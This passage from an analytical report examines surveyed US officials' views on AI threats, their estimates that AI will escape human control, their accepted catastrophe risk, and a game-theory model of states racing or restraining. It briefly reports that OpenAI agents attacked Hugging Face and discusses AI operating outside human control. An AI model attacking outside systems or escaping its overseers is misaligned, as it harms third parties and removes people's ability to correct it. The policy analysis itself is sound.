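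When respondents ranked the three greatest threats AI posed to national security, 72 percent included misuse by adversaries and 39 percent included people gradually ceding decisions to AI. Their greatest worry about the military use of AI was that it would speed up operations until commanders couldn't keep up. Fully autonomous lethal weapons came next, followed by the loss of American technological superiority to adversaries' AI.

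The median respondent saw a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or higher. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59 percent both ranked misuse among the top threats and gave at least a 10 percent chance of losing control. Many respondents therefore held the weapon and hazard frames together.

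Far fewer respondents, 26 percent, saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050. That period is longer than the ten years in the question about control, so many respondents must have thought that AI could escape human control without killing millions. They may have understood loss of control differently, from an agent breaking into a website to a machine taking over a country.

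The survey also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. About a third of respondents set the limit below 1 percent and 12 percent set it at 20 percent or higher, while nearly a quarter were too uncertain to name one. *Superintelligence Strategy* had warned that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. It contrasted this with the physicist Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

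Of the 56 people who gave the institute a number for both questions, 61 percent rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the limit they would accept. Twenty-five of them, fewer than half, put the risk above their limit, and nine put it in the same range. The summary of findings therefore overstates the result when it says that most respondents think the risk already exceeds what they would accept.

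Thirty-eight percent of respondents wanted policy to balance speed and safety, 32 percent leaned toward safety and 29 percent toward speed. Sixty-one percent supported arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 percent opposed them. In the written comments, some respondents emphasized winning the competition, while others favored moving resources to arms control even if that meant less capability.

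These figures may not represent the views of American officials in general. IST recruited respondents through its professional contacts and their suggestions, sent 350 invitations, and offered $150 for a completed survey. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge, people who already worry about AI were probably more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey and was a partner in the project, campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. All respondents saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favored those near the top. But the survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so concern about control may have grown since.

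OpenAI's interviews show how one person can combine frames, but they are weaker evidence of how common each view is. Pruet and colleagues thank 18 people for speaking with them, including former senior officials, managers of nuclear weapons laboratories and OpenAI's own chief economist. They don't explain how they chose these people, what they asked them or how many held each view.

Pat Fitch, a deputy director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, described AI as a strategic asset, saying, "The most important thing is to get there first." For Anne Neuberger, who had been Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, the frame depended on whose secrets AI uncovered. She saw both a "massive opportunity and massive risk" in this ability, the risk being that enemies could use it to find patterns in American operations. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the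 Pentagon's Joint AI Center, described the uncertainty that leads officials to hedge, saying that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

OpenAI chose which remarks to print, and it sells AI to the Pentagon. Its paper concludes that AI laboratories should give governments more technical information. That may be good advice, but following it would also give companies like OpenAI more influence. The interviews are not fully independent of the survey, since Shanahan co-wrote its foreword.

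### When the frames conflict

An official can want both a lead in AI and safety, but sometimes has to choose between them. In an illustrative game with numbers invented for this report, two states each decide whether to race or show restraint. If racing carries no shared risk, each state gets 3 when both show restraint and 2 when both race. A state that races alone gets 4, and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

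Now suppose that each state that races also lowers both sides' payoffs by *h*, the chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do. In the table, state A's payoff comes first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −*h*, 4 − *h* |
| A races | 4 − *h*, −*h* | 2 − 2*h*, 2 − 2*h* |

Against a restrained rival, racing pays 4 − *h* and restraint pays 3, so racing is better if *h* is below 1. Against a racing rival, racing pays 2 − 2*h* and restraint pays −*h*, so racing is better if *h* is below 2. This gives three possibilities:

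- **If *h* is below 1, racing is always best.** The danger can be real without changing what either state does. At *h* = 0.9, both race and get 0.2 each, though they could have had 3.
- **If *h* is between 1 and 2, each state does best to match the other.** Restraint pays if the chance that the rival will restrain is greater than 2 − *h*. At *h* = 1.5, that means more than 50 percent, so talks that build confidence could change the outcome.
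- **If *h* is above 2, restraint is always best.** An official who believes this has no reason to race, even against a rival who does.

The asset and hazard frames therefore conflict most when the danger is real but *h* is below 1, because each state has a reason to race toward a result that both would rather avoid. Disagreement about the danger makes things worse. Suppose one government believes *h* is 0.5 and the other correctly believes it is 1.5. The first will race, the second will expect this and race too, and each will end up with −1. Persuading only one government of the danger would therefore not prevent the race.

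A penalty can help sustain mutual restraint. Suppose a state that races against a restrained rival expects to lose a further *d* through sanctions or sabotage. Its payoff from racing is then 4 − *h* − *d*, so mutual restraint holds if *h* + *d* is greater than 1. If *h* is 0.5, a *d* of 0.6 is enough. Because *d* depends on the chance of being caught, a punishment that lowers the payoff by 2 gives a *d* of only 0.6 if inspectors catch 30 percent of violations.

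But the penalty does not affect a state whose rival is also racing, so mutual racing also remains stable as long as *h* is below 2. With *h* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.6, a state would need to be about 94 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. Inspections and penalties can preserve an agreement under these conditions, but they are unlikely to produce one between states that distrust each other.

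The game leaves out a lot. Real states choose repeatedly, so they can reward restraint and punish racing over many years, which makes cooperation easier. They also have more than one rival, and companies may race whatever their governments prefer. Sabotage has drawbacks for the state that carries it out and could start a war. States also start from unequal positions. The leader has more to lose from a pause that lets others catch up, while the follower has more to fear from a sudden breakthrough.

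The game also treats *h* as fixed and the same for both states. Supporters of winning first and making AI safe afterward would object that a careful leader could use its lead to reduce the danger. If so, racing could be reasonable even for someone who takes the hazard seriously, provided the leader does slow down and its rival isn't close behind. The game leaves out terrorists. Both states could keep dangerous models from them whether or not they raced, so the weapon frame conflicts less with the other two, at least until non-proliferation means restricting a country's own open-weight models.
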